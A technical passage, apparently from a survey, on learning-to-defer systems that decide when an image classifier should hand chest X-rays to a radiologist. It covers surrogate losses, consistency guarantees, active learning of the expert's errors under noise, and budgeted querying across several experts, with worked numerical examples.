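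The required sample grows so quickly because of this square. With $n$ random cases, the guarantee for the surrogate loss tightens like $1/\sqrt n$, but the guarantee for the deferral loss tightens only like $1/n^{1/4}$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ cases, up to a logarithmic factor, while minimising the deferral loss directly would take on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about sixteen times as many cases with the surrogate, compared with about four times as many with direct minimisation.

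The square comes from the logarithmic loss itself. In the worked example, deferral beats the classifier by 0.2, and a system that wrongly keeps the images has a surrogate loss at least 0.0125 above the minimum. If the radiologist were right 72 percent of the time, deferral would beat the classifier by only 0.02, and the same mistake could leave the surrogate loss as little as 0.00014 above its minimum. Making the advantage of deferral 10 times smaller therefore makes this smallest possible gap about 89 times smaller. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) prove stronger guarantees for problems in which such near-ties are rare.

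Charusaie and colleagues derived the $1/\varepsilon^4$ rate for training cases that all have expert predictions. If an error model fills in the predictions, most of those cases need only true labels. Applying the calibration bound to the predicted losses and adding the cost of the error model's mistakes gives

$$L-L^*\;\le\;2\Delta+\sqrt{16\,C K\,s},$$

where $s$ is how far the surrogate loss, computed with the filled-in predictions, is above its minimum. The radiologist's readings are needed to reduce $\Delta$, while the hospital can reduce $s$ with images from its files. Charusaie and colleagues do not state this combined bound, but it follows from theirs.

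More images can't always bring $s$ close to zero, because a limited class may contain no model whose surrogate loss is near the minimum over all functions. If the best model in the class is 0.01 above that minimum, the second term never falls below $\sqrt{32\times0.01}$, or about 0.57, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

### How a consistent loss can miss a perfect system

The earlier example of clouded lungs shows that this is a practical problem as well as a weakness of the bound. In that example, pneumonia clouds exactly one lung, and the radiologist misreads only the images with both clouded. Let $a$ be 1 if the left lung is clouded and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for the right lung. Each of the three scores must be a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ plus a constant.

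This class contains a perfect system. It gives label 0 a score of 0, label 1 a score of $b-a-\tfrac12$, and deferral a score of $a-b-\tfrac12$. It defers images in which only the left lung is clouded and classifies the rest correctly.

Minimising Mozannar and Sontag's loss over the same class gives a different system. The next table shows its normalised scores, calculated from the exact share of each type of image, so more data would not change them.

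| Clouded lungs | Share of cases | True label | Label 0 | Label 1 | Defer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.60 | defers, right |
| One | 50% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 | defers, right |
| Both | 24% | 0 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.22 | answers 1, wrong |

The deferral loss is 0.24, the same as with staged learning. The system defers the images with one clouded lung, but minimizing the loss still raises label 1's score on them. Because the scores are linear, this also raises label 1's score on the images with both lungs clouded, where the classifier has to answer 0.

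Mozannar and Sontag's loss has an optional weight that can remove the reward for fitting images the expert reads correctly. Setting this weight to zero would solve the lung example, although the system would defer 76 percent of cases. But the loss would no longer be Bayes-consistent. In the worked example with a radiologist who is right 60 percent of the time whatever the label, the scores would be 0.28 for label 1, 0.12 for label 0 and 0.60 for deferral, so the system would defer even though the classifier is right 70 percent of the time.

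### Losses that find a perfect system

Mozannar and colleagues proposed a surrogate that lets the system choose between fitting the label and deferring. They call it RealizableSurrogate:

$$-2\log\big(p_y(x)+\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp(x)\big).$$

When the expert is right, this loss depends only on the sum of the two scores. In the lung example, multiplying all the perfect system's raw scores by a large enough number therefore brings the loss as close to zero as desired. The same change makes Mozannar and Sontag's loss grow without limit, because the deferral score is close to zero for many images that the radiologist reads correctly.

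This surrogate is realizable-consistent, which means that if a class contains a system with zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within that class finds one. This guarantee requires that multiplying all of a system's scores by any constant gives another system in the class, as it does for linear models and many neural networks. Unlike Mozannar and Sontag's loss, the surrogate is not convex, so gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum. In the researchers' tests on linear problems with a perfect solution, minimising it still gave zero training error.

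They could not determine whether their loss was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, for experts whose answer is a fixed function of the input. They did so with a broader family of losses,

$$c\,\Psi(p_y)+(1-c)\,\Psi(p_y+p_\perp),$$

where $c$ is the cost of deferring and $\Psi$ is a function that never increases. With $\Psi(u)=-\log u$ and $c$ equal to 1 when the expert errs and 0 otherwise, this is half of the 2023 loss.

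The restriction to a fixed function matters for a radiologist who uses the patient's notes. Suppose the label probabilities are again 0.7 and 0.3, and the radiologist is right 72 percent of the time whatever the label. The 2023 loss is smallest with scores of 0.48 for label 1, 0.14 for label 0 and 0.38 for deferral, so the system classifies the images itself, although the radiologist is slightly more accurate (72 percent against 70). Mozannar and Sontag's loss is smallest with scores of 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42, so the system correctly defers.

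Using $\Psi(u)=1-u$ avoids this problem, and Mao and colleagues proved in the same 2024 paper that this choice is both realizable-consistent and Bayes-consistent for any cost between 0 and 1, including the probability that an inconsistent expert errs. But this version can be hard to train, because the gradient nearly vanishes when the model gives the correct actions very low scores. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with 8 to 32 simulated experts, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* found that a multi-expert version left the classifier about 10 percent accurate, no better than guessing.

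Researchers have also proved H-consistency bounds, which compare a system with the best one in its own class. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) argues that these are more informative than bounds like the one above. H-consistency bounds include the difference between the lowest average surrogate loss that a single model can reach and the average of the lowest losses reachable on each image separately. In the lung example, this difference is about 0.79 under Mozannar and Sontag's loss, even though a perfect system exists. An H-consistency bound therefore does not guarantee that minimizing the loss will find that system.

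In 2025, Mao and colleagues extended realizable consistency to several experts and to fixed classifiers, such as one a hospital cannot retrain. Earlier losses for a fixed classifier had this property only when the penalty for consulting each expert was constant, so the penalty could not depend on where the expert errs.

### How much the choice of loss matters in practice

Mozannar and colleagues compared the methods on synthetic and real data. The last column of the next table shows the common version of staged learning, which compares the expert's estimated chance of being right with the classifier's.

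| Dataset | RealizableSurrogate | Mozannar and Sontag's loss | Comparing confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, perfect linear pair exists | 97.9% | 89.1% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10H | 96.9% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| Very noisy photographs | 75.5% | 70.7% | 74.3% |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 91.3% | 90.8% | 90.5% |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.6% | 96.3% | 97.8% |

The new loss has a clear advantage on the synthetic problem, but on real data it does at most slightly better than comparing confidence. The version in the table mixes in an ordinary classification loss, with a weight chosen on separate validation data. This helps the classifier learn from deferred images, but the mixed loss no longer has realizable consistency. The X-ray results use a randomly chosen annotator's answer for each image, so they do not show how well any method adapts to one radiologist.

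The researchers recommend trying confidence comparison first, and using the integer program when data are limited and linear models are suitable. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* proposes a surrogate whose deferral rule also compares confidence. It trains the classifier on the true labels and a separate output to predict whether the expert was right. With one expert and enough weight on the expert-correctness term, the deferral loss exceeds the best possible by at most $2\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess surrogate loss.

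An error model that produces probabilities can replace that separate output, without pseudo-labels. But unless the two parts share layers, the expert's answers don't affect the classifier. In the lung example, the classifier would again predict 1 when both lungs are clouded, and the deferral loss would again be 0.24. A hospital with a flexible classifier may lose little this way. With a small classifier and a radiologist whose errors depend only on the image, RealizableSurrogate with hard pseudo-labels is a better choice, because it can train the classifier to make its mistakes on images the radiologist reads correctly.

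## When the expert's errors are rare or inconsistent

DoD's logarithmic query count requires a small disagreement coefficient and a radiologist whose errors depend only on the image. Ordinary radiologists can violate both conditions. A good radiologist may err only on a small, hard-to-find group of images, and any radiologist may read the same image differently on different days.

### Finding the first error

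Suppose cloudiness scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the radiologist misreads exactly the images whose scores fall in an unknown interval holding 2 percent of cases. The error models are all the possible intervals, including the empty one. A random image misses the error interval with probability 0.98. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misreading, the hospital therefore needs

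$$0.98^n\le0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln0.05}{\ln0.98}\approx148.3,$$

or 149 queries.

DoD does no better than random sampling at this stage. Correct readings barely shrink the disagreement region, as in Hanneke's example of the tiny rectangle, so DoD draws from almost the whole collection.

The disagreement coefficient reflects this. Let $w$ be the width of the true interval, and consider the error models that differ from it on at most a share $t$ of cases. If $t$ is less than $w$, each of these models must overlap the true interval, with both ends at most $t$ away from the true ends. They disagree on two strips of width $2t$, which gives a ratio of 4. If $t$ is slightly more than $w$, the set also includes tiny intervals anywhere on the scale, because each of them differs from the truth on little more than $w$. The disagreement region is then the whole scale, and the ratio is $1/t$. For an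 interval away from the edges of the scale,

$$\theta_D=\max\{4,\,1/w\}.$$

| Share of cases the expert misreads | $\theta_D$ | Random queries for a 95% chance of one error | Radiologist's time at 2.79 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 | 1.3 hours |
| 5% | 20 | 59 | 2.7 hours |
| 2% | 50 | 149 | 6.9 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 13.9 hours |
| 0.5% | 200 | 598 | 27.8 hours |

The coefficient grows without limit as $w$ shrinks, so lecture notes from the University of Washington list it as infinite for intervals. With a coefficient of 50 and a target of 1 percent, the earlier formula for 1,000 candidate error models guarantees that DoD needs at most 8,295 queries, compared with 990 for random sampling.

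After the first misreading, the hospital knows one point inside the interval and can bisect for each end separately. Locating both ends to within 0.001 then takes at most 19 more queries, even without using the earlier correct readings. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point in general terms: learning an interval takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries from scratch but only $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ once the learner has one example from inside it, and the coefficient falls to at most 4.

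### Guiding the early search

In the method of Beygelzimer and colleagues, a person searches for that first example. For instance, someone building a hate speech filter can find hateful posts much faster by searching the web than by labelling random text. A hospital could ask the radiologist which images they find difficult, or look for known misreadings from a previous job. Such records are a biased sample, but one misreading is enough to start the bisection.

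The method also works when the error region consists of several intervals. The learner starts with a single error model, which predicts that the expert never errs. A known misreading rules that model out, so the learner runs CAL on models with one interval. It then asks the person for an error that all the surviving models miss. If the person finds one, the learner allows another interval. For $k$ intervals, the disagreement coefficient is at most $4k$, and the person searches at most about $k+\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ times.

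Without a known error, the hospital can still spread its queries evenly. Images with scores of 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 0.98 make 49 queries, and any error interval wider than 0.02 must contain one of them. This takes a third as many queries as random sampling, which could still miss the interval, but the number doubles whenever the interval's width halves. The method is also hard to extend beyond one feature, because with two, a long thin error region can lie between two rows of a grid.

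If the classifier is fixed, the search can also skip the images on which the classifier is known to be accurate, say 80 percent of the total. If the 2 percent interval lies in the remaining 20 percent, it makes up a tenth of the images left to search, and 29 queries give a 95 percent chance of finding it. If the interval lies elsewhere, the search will miss it, but the classifier would have handled those images anyway.

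When a search finds no errors, when to stop depends on whether the learner must prove that its model is good. Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman, in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, distinguish between finding a good model and proving that it is good. If the radiologist never errs, the model "never errs" is correct before the first query. A hospital will usually want proof before relying on the radiologist, though, and proving that no error interval wider than $\varepsilon$ exists still takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries. If the learner needs no proof, the paper shows that the number of queries eventually grows more slowly than $1/\varepsilon$ for every class with a finite VC dimension.

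An undetected error region covering 2 percent of cases can raise the deferral loss by at most 0.02. This increase is small on average, but the loss weights all errors equally, so it doesn't reflect that these errors would all affect patients with the same kind of image.

### How often radiologists contradict themselves

Researchers measure consistency by giving the same images to the same reader twice. In *Reproducibility of a protocol for standardized reading of chest X-rays of children*, three readers agreed with their own earlier interpretations 95.5, 84 and 94.7 percent of the time. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists classified 65 lung CT scans as normal or abnormal, and each changed their answer on 11 to 21 scans when they read them again. Finer distinctions are harder to repeat. A radiologist in *COVID-19 pneumonia chest radiographic severity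 score* graded 1,208 chest X-rays twice and chose the same severity class for 69 percent of them.

If the true label stays the same, a radiologist who changes a yes-or-no answer was right once and wrong once. An error model that depends only on the image cannot predict both outcomes, so the assumption behind DoD fails for all of these radiologists on at least some images.

### How one slip can eliminate the right model

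Suppose the earlier radiologist, who misreads images with scores above 0.70, also occasionally misreads easier ones. The first query has a score of 0.50, and the radiologist happens to misread it. DoD discards every cut-off above 0.50, including the correct one. All its later queries have scores below 0.50, where the radiologist is usually right, so the remaining cut-offs converge on 0.50. The final error model is wrong about every image between 0.50 and 0.70, which is 20 percent of cases.

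More queries won't correct this. The surviving models all predict an error above 0.50, so DoD never queries those images again. If it queries one image at a time, some model always fits all the answers, so the mistake goes undetected. With a 5 percent chance of a slip on each reading, the chance of at least one slip in 27 queries is about 75 percent. Any slip eliminates the correct cut-off, though one near 0.70 would do little harm.

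Algorithms for noisy data avoid this by tolerating some mismatches. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) describes a common test. The learner fits the best model to all the answers so far, then fits the best model that makes the opposite prediction on the new image. It queries the image only if the two fit about equally well. For example, if the best error model matches 96 of 100 answers, the learner queries the image when the best opposing model matches 95, but can infer the outcome when it matches only 70. Other algorithms use importance-weighted querying, which queries each image with some probability and reweights the answers accordingly.

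### What noise costs in the worst case

Let $\nu$ be the share of outcomes that the best error model in the class gets wrong, and let $\varepsilon$ now be how far above $\nu$ the learned model's error may be. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) restates Hanneke's query count for this setting, which is of order

$$\theta\Big(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}+\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)\Big(d\log\theta+\log\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\delta}\Big).$$

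The first bracket shows the effect of noise. The next table gives its value, using natural logarithms.

| Target $\varepsilon$ | $\nu=0$ | $\nu=5\%$ | $\nu=20\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 | 4.0 | 19 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 30 | 405 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 2,507 | 40,007 |

Noise has little effect on the number of queries as long as the target error $\varepsilon$ is no smaller than the noise rate. Below that rate, the number of queries no longer grows only logarithmically in $1/\varepsilon$, and each tenfold reduction in $\varepsilon$ takes up to a hundred times as many queries.

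Choosing queries more cleverly cannot avoid this in general. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*, explain why with an example that goes back to Kääriäinen (2006). Suppose there is only one kind of image, and the radiologist reads it correctly with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ or $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. All queries are then alike, so the learner can only count correct answers, and any method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries to tell the two cases apart.

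For example, a hospital might want to know whether a radiologist is right on 45 or 55 percent of such images. It collects $n$ answers and chooses 55 percent if more than half are correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance of choosing wrongly is at most $e^{-2n(0.05)^2}$, so 95 percent confidence requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln20}{2\times0.05^2}\approx599.1.$$

That is 600 answers, or about 28 hours of reading. The inequality is conservative, and a normal approximation gives about 270 answers. Distinguishing 49.5 percent from 50.5 percent would take a hundred times as many answers under either calculation.

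Learning the errors of a perfectly consistent radiologist can take just as many predictions. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that the same lower bound holds without any noise when the class does not contain the correct model. Suppose two error models differ only on a group of images, and the radiologist misreads about half of the group in a pattern that neither model captures. To pick the better model, the hospital again has to estimate the share of misreadings by counting them.

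Choosing the queries still helps in noisy problems, though by less than in realizable ones. Hanneke proves in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that the leading term of the best possible query count is always smaller than for random sampling, by a factor proportional to $\nu$, the error rate of the best error model. Earlier general bounds multiplied this term by the disagreement coefficient or a similar quantity, so they guaranteed an improvement only for some classes. The improvement is largest when the expert is nearly consistent. Ignoring constants, if the best error model mispredicts a radiologist's outcomes 5 percent of the time, active learning would need about a twentieth as many queries as random sampling.

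A different approach aims only for an error of order $\nu$ and doesn't try to get closer to the best model. If some algorithm can do this with $m^*$ queries, the method in *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) needs on the order of $m^*\log|H|$ queries, where $|H|$ is the number of candidate models. For 1,000 candidate models, $\log|H|$ is about 7.

### Why near-ties matter little

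These worst cases depend on outcomes that are close to a coin flip. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that active learning needs essentially as few queries as in a realizable problem if the chance of a slip stays well below one half everywhere and the class contains the best error model.

Moderate inconsistency increases the number of queries needed in the cut-off example. Suppose the radiologist departs from the usual pattern on 5 percent of readings. The hospital can still bisect, but at each step it queries 13 images with almost the same score and takes the majority answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, all seven majorities match the usual pattern with probability at least 95 percent. This takes 91 queries instead of seven, but the total still grows only slightly faster than $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

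Near-ties take many expert answers to resolve, but leaving them unresolved adds little to the deferral loss. Suppose the classifier is right on half of the images in the 45-or-55-percent example. Choosing wrongly between it and the radiologist then adds 5 percentage points to the error rate on those images. If they make up 2 percent of cases, the deferral loss rises by only 0.001. If the classifier is instead right on 70 percent of them, it should handle them whether the radiologist's accuracy is 45 or 55 percent, so the 600 answers would be wasted.

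The number of answers needed depends on the gap between the radiologist's accuracy and the classifier's, not on how far the radiologist's accuracy is from 50 percent, where a yes-or-no error model changes its prediction. If the classifier is right 70 percent of the time and the radiologist 90 percent, 38 answers are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the radiologist is better.

A learner that queries wherever it is unsure can waste most of its budget on images whose outcomes are nearly even. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, call this behaviour noise-seeking. They prove that for any sufficiently large budget $B$, there is a problem in which every learner of this type has an excess error of at least order $1/B$. Such a learner keeps querying images whose outcomes are exactly even, where either prediction is equally good, and queries too few of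 the images where a wrong prediction would increase the excess error.

### Querying only when the answer could change the decision

Cost-sensitive active learning addresses this problem directly. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) estimates the expected cost of every possible label on an image. Its algorithm, COAL, keeps all the cost models that fit past answers reasonably well and computes the range of costs they predict for each label. It asks for a label's cost only if the range is wide and the label could still have the lowest cost.

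In deferral, only the radiologist's error rate is unknown. If the classifier errs on 30 percent of images of a certain kind, the hospital can apply the rule as follows.

| Possible range of the radiologist's error rate | Decision | Query? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | defer | no |
| 20% to 40% | unsettled | yes |
| 45% to 55% | keep | no |

Krishnamurthy and colleagues' assumption for cost-sensitive active learning is considerably weaker than DoD's assumption of a perfect error model, although Charusaie and colleagues describe the two as identical. Krishnamurthy and colleagues require the model class to contain the correct expected costs, but they allow individual costs to be noisy. An inconsistent radiologist can therefore satisfy their condition but not DoD's.

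Without a further condition on the noise, COAL offers little improvement over random sampling in the worst case. If the best label always has a lower cost than the others by some fixed margin, the number of queries COAL makes grows only logarithmically with the number of images it processes. On a Reuters collection of news articles, COAL reached a lower test cost than random sampling with a sixteenth of the queries.

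### Learning where a cheap labeller departs from the truth

Zhang and Chaudhuri's main algorithm also learns a person's error region, but for a different purpose. They want a classifier that agrees with an experienced physician, whose labels are expensive. A medical resident provides cheaper labels that are sometimes wrong. A difference classifier predicts where the two disagree, so the learner can use the resident's label where it predicts they agree.

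The obvious version of this idea fails. If the difference classifier misses a disagreement, the learner accepts a wrong label as true, and collecting more data will not remove the resulting bias. A false alarm only wastes one of the physician's labels. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore put a strict limit on missed differences and minimise the number of predicted differences within that limit. On a sample of $m$ cases, with $g(x)=1$ for a predicted difference, they solve

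$$\min_g\sum_{i=1}^m g(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^m(1-g(x_i))\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the labels differ on } x_i]\le\frac{m\varepsilon}{256\,p},$$

where $p$ is the share of all cases in the current disagreement region. The sample comes only from this region, so the limit allows missed differences on at most $\varepsilon/256$ of all cases.

Training the difference classifier only on the disagreement region saves labels, because outside it the learner can already infer the physician's answer and doesn't need to ask either person. If $d'$ is the VC dimension of the class of difference classifiers, training one on all cases would take on the order of $d'/\varepsilon$ of the physician's labels, while training it on the region takes on the order of $d'p/\varepsilon$. When the region has shrunk to a tenth of cases ($p = 0.1$), this is a tenth as many labels. The learner trains a new difference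 classifier each time the region changes.

Let $\nu$ here be the error of the best classifier for the physician's labels and $d$ the VC dimension of its class. Up to logarithmic factors, the total number of physician labels is at most of order

$$A\,d\Big(\frac{\nu^2}{\varepsilon^2}+1\Big)+\theta\,d'\Big(\frac{\nu}{\varepsilon}+1\Big).$$

The first term is for learning the target classifier. Its factor $A$ replaces the usual disagreement coefficient and is smaller when the difference classifier can predict agreement on much of the disagreement region. The second term is for learning the difference classifier, and in noisy problems it grows more slowly than the first as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In one example with flat boundaries in $k$ dimensions, the method reduces the leading term by a factor of up to about $\sqrt k$, which is ten for 100 features. The reduction is this large only if a difference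 classifier that misses no differences predicts them on at most about a share $\nu$ of cases. It shrinks as the classifier predicts differences on a larger share.

These rates describe how sample requirements scale and don't provide practical budgets. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$, $d'=5$ and a region containing a tenth of cases, the printed formula for $m$ gives about 55 million.

Charusaie and colleagues note the resemblance to their own problem, but the scarce and plentiful answers change places.

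| | Zhang and Chaudhuri | Deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce answers | the physician's correct labels | the radiologist's predictions |
| Plentiful answers | the resident's labels | the true labels on file |
| Use of the learned region | decides whose label to buy during training | helps decide who answers each new case |

The limit on missed differences is still useful in deferral, where a missed difference is an image that the radiologist misreads but the error model predicts they will read correctly. If such images make up at most 1 percent of cases, and the system defers only when the model predicts a correct reading, the radiologist's errors add at most 0.01 to the deferral loss. A false alarm leaves the image to the classifier, so it does no harm if the classifier gets the image right.

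Random errors make this limit very restrictive. If the radiologist errs on 5 percent of every kind of image, the error model can meet the 1 percent limit only by predicting errors on at least 80 percent of cases. The system could then defer at most 20 percent of cases to the radiologist, even if the radiologist is much better than the classifier on the rest. Zhang and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their algorithm does poorly when the cheap labels are random corruptions of the correct ones.

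*Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that can handle such corruption without needing a realizable difference classifier. On a corrupted version of MNIST, a handwritten-digit dataset, it used significantly fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues say the 2015 algorithm requires realizability, but a difference classifier that always predicts a difference is enough for that algorithm's accuracy guarantee, although it saves no labels.

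### Abstaining at a fixed price

Another way to handle near-ties is to let the learned model abstain. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy set the loss for abstaining slightly below the average loss of a random guess, for instance at 0.49 instead of 0.5. In their example with one kind of image, abstaining has a loss of $\tfrac12-p$, where $p$ is the reduction, and the best classifier's error rate is $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$. The learner can abstain without making any queries, and its loss exceeds the best classifier's by only $\varepsilon-p$, which is within the target.

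They prove that this works for any distribution of cases and labels. The learner comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier after a number of queries of order

$$\frac{d\,\theta}{p^2}\,\log^2\Big(\frac{d}{p\,\varepsilon\,\delta}\Big).$$

When $\theta$ is bounded, this is an exponential saving over the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. The saving appears only at strict targets, because an abstention penalty of 0.49 makes $1/p^2$ equal to 10,000, as large as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a target of 1 percent. Zhu and Nowak later found an efficient algorithm with a similar guarantee. It abstains only when the chance of a positive label is within $p$ of one half.

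Although both papers suggest passing difficult cases to a human expert, their theorems do not cover deferral. The penalty for abstaining is fixed and known, whereas the penalty for deferring is the radiologist's error rate, which varies from image to image and must be learned from the queries. The guarantee also compares the learner with the best classifier that cannot abstain. Zhu and Nowak show that the exponential saving disappears if the comparison is with the best classifier that can abstain, because the learner must then choose correctly even where answering and abstaining are almost equally good. The theory of deferral uses the harder comparison, with the best system that can defer.

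In a deferral system, the hospital can measure the classifier's error rate from its files. If the remaining models of the radiologist's errors put the radiologist's advantage over the classifier on some kind of image at no more than 2 percentage points, the hospital can let the classifier handle those images and stop querying the radiologist about them. This raises the error rate on those images by at most 2 percentage points and leaves the radiologist more time for images where the difference could be large.

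## Dividing a query budget among several experts

A hospital with several radiologists has to choose which images to ask about and whom to ask. Showing every image to every radiologist multiplies the number of predictions needed by the number of radiologists. The algorithm that DeSalvo and colleagues published in October 2025 asks at most one expert about each image. It also works when no candidate model is perfect, because it never discards a candidate over a single answer.

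### One round of budgeted deferral

The algorithm trains a router, which extends the rejector to several experts. In the main version, the hospital has already trained its classifier and counts it as one of the $n_e$ experts. For each image $x$, a router divides a total score of 1 among the experts, and the system uses the expert with the highest score. With $s_k(x)$ for the score of expert $k$ and $m_k$ for that expert's prediction, the router's surrogate loss on one image is

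$$\sum_{k=1}^{n_e}\mathbb{1}[m_k=y]\,\big(-\log s_k(x)\big).$$

A router therefore has a low loss if it gives high scores to experts who are right. The hospital starts with a finite list $R$ of candidate routers and repeats five steps.

1. Take the next image, with its true label.
2. Draw one expert at random, giving each the same chance.
3. Find the highest and lowest losses that the surviving routers would have if this expert were right. Query the expert with a probability $p$ equal to the difference.
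4. If the query takes place, give the answer a weight of $n_e/p$.
5. Compute each router's average weighted loss over all rounds so far. Discard every router whose average exceeds the lowest by more than a slack $\Delta_t$, which shrinks over time.

Suppose there are two experts, and the draw picks a radiologist whom the two surviving routers score at 0.9 and 0.6. The query probability is $-\log0.6-(-\log0.9)$, or about 0.41, and the weight is $2/0.405$, or about 4.9.

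| | Router 1 | Router 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the radiologist | 0.9 | 0.6 | |
| Loss if the radiologist is right | 0.105 | 0.511 | 0.405 |
| Weighted loss if the radiologist is right | 0.52 | 2.52 | 2 |
| Weighted loss if the radiologist is wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct reading thus counts against router 2, but only by 2 points in a total that the algorithm divides by the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, this answer changes the gap between the two averages by 0.002. (The theory also rescales the losses to lie between 0 and 1, which the example doesn't need.)

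With two experts, 1,000 routers and 95 percent confidence, the slack given by the printed formula stays above 2 for about the first 540 rounds. No router can be eliminated during those rounds, because two surviving routers never differ by more than 2 points in a single round.

### Why the answers carry weights

The weights come from *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008), whose algorithm is designed to find the best model even when every model makes some errors. CAL can fail at this even with an unlimited budget. The importance-weighted algorithm queries each case with some probability and weights each queried case by the inverse of that probability, so cases that were unlikely to be queried count for more.

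In the example, the algorithm randomly selects the radiologist in half of such rounds and makes the query in 41 percent of those, so it queries the radiologist in about 20 percent of such rounds. Weighting each query by 4.9 brings the average contribution back to 1, which makes the estimated loss correct on average. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes that this holds for any selection rule that gives every case a positive chance of being selected.

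A query with probability 0.01 would have a weight of 100, or 200 with two experts. Weights this large normally make an estimate erratic, but the probability is this low only if the surviving routers have almost the same loss, so the weight multiplies a tiny difference. The product is never more than $n_e$, which limits how much any one mistake by the radiologist can change the estimate. Later answers can outweigh the mistake, whereas DoD might already have discarded the correct error model.

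The last row of the table shows a weakness. A wrong reading adds nothing to any router's loss, so it has the same effect on the estimates as making no query. It still uses up part of the query budget, but the hospital learns about the radiologist's errors only indirectly, from the absence of correct readings.

The uniform draw is also inefficient when one of the experts is the classifier, which the hospital can run on every image without using its query budget. With one classifier and one radiologist, half of the draws pick the classifier. The hospital could instead add the classifier's exact loss in every round and use the random query only for the radiologist. The estimate would still be correct on average, and the weight in the example would fall from 4.9 to 2.5. DeSalvo and colleagues do not include this change, but they give a version that trains the classifier and router together, with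 similar guarantees.

The query probability depends on the ratio between the highest and lowest scores that the surviving routers give an expert, whether or not the system might use that expert. If a radiologist's scores range from 0.05 to 0.15, none of these routers would send the image to that radiologist. Yet the difference in loss is $\log3$, or about 1.10, which is 2.7 times the difference for scores of 0.6 and 0.9. COAL, the cost-sensitive algorithm of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, would skip this query because it queries only options that could still be the best. However, it may query several options for the same case.

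### What the guarantees cover

Write $\mathcal E(r)$ for a router's average surrogate loss over all cases and $\mathcal E^*$ for the lowest value in $R$. After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen router $r_T$ satisfies

$$\mathcal E(r_T)-\mathcal E^*\;\le\;2(n_e+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\,\log\frac{2T(T-1)|R|^2}{\delta}}.$$

With 1,000 routers and 95 percent confidence, bringing the right side down to 0.1 takes about 1.3 million rounds for two experts and 20 million for ten. Each round uses an image with a true label, but not necessarily a query. The expected number of queries is at most

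$$4\theta K\Big(\mathcal E^*T+O\big((n_e+1)\sqrt{T\log(|R|T/\delta)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a version of the disagreement coefficient for losses. The constant $K$, called the slope asymmetry, limits how much more two routers can differ over all the experts than over only the correct ones.

If $\mathcal E^*$ is zero, the number of queries grows like $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. The excess loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ queries, about as many as random sampling needs in a realizable problem. A sharper analysis in the same paper reduces the growth to the cube of $\log T$, which restores the exponential saving.

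If $\mathcal E^*$ is positive, the term $\mathcal E^*T$ eventually dominates. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that no active learning method can avoid such a linear term, which is consistent with the lower bounds for noisy experts. Since the algorithm makes at most one query per round, the bound is informative only if $4\theta K\mathcal E^*$ is less than 1. With two experts, $K$ is at least 2, so if $\theta=1$, $\mathcal E^*$ must be below 0.125.

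This condition is hard to meet when the experts are good, because $\mathcal E^*$ measures the surrogate loss, not the system's error rate. When two experts are both right, their scores must still add up to 1, so the loss before rescaling is at least $2\log2$, or about 1.39. Two competent radiologists are both right on most images, so the linear term is large even if the router never chooses one who is wrong.

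The query bound also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. When all of them are wrong, every router has a loss of zero, and the constant $K$ has no finite value. DeSalvo and colleagues suggest meeting this condition by adding experts. Four experts who each err independently on 10 percent of images would all be wrong on only one image in 10,000. But radiologists tend to find the same images difficult, and each additional expert loosens both bounds.

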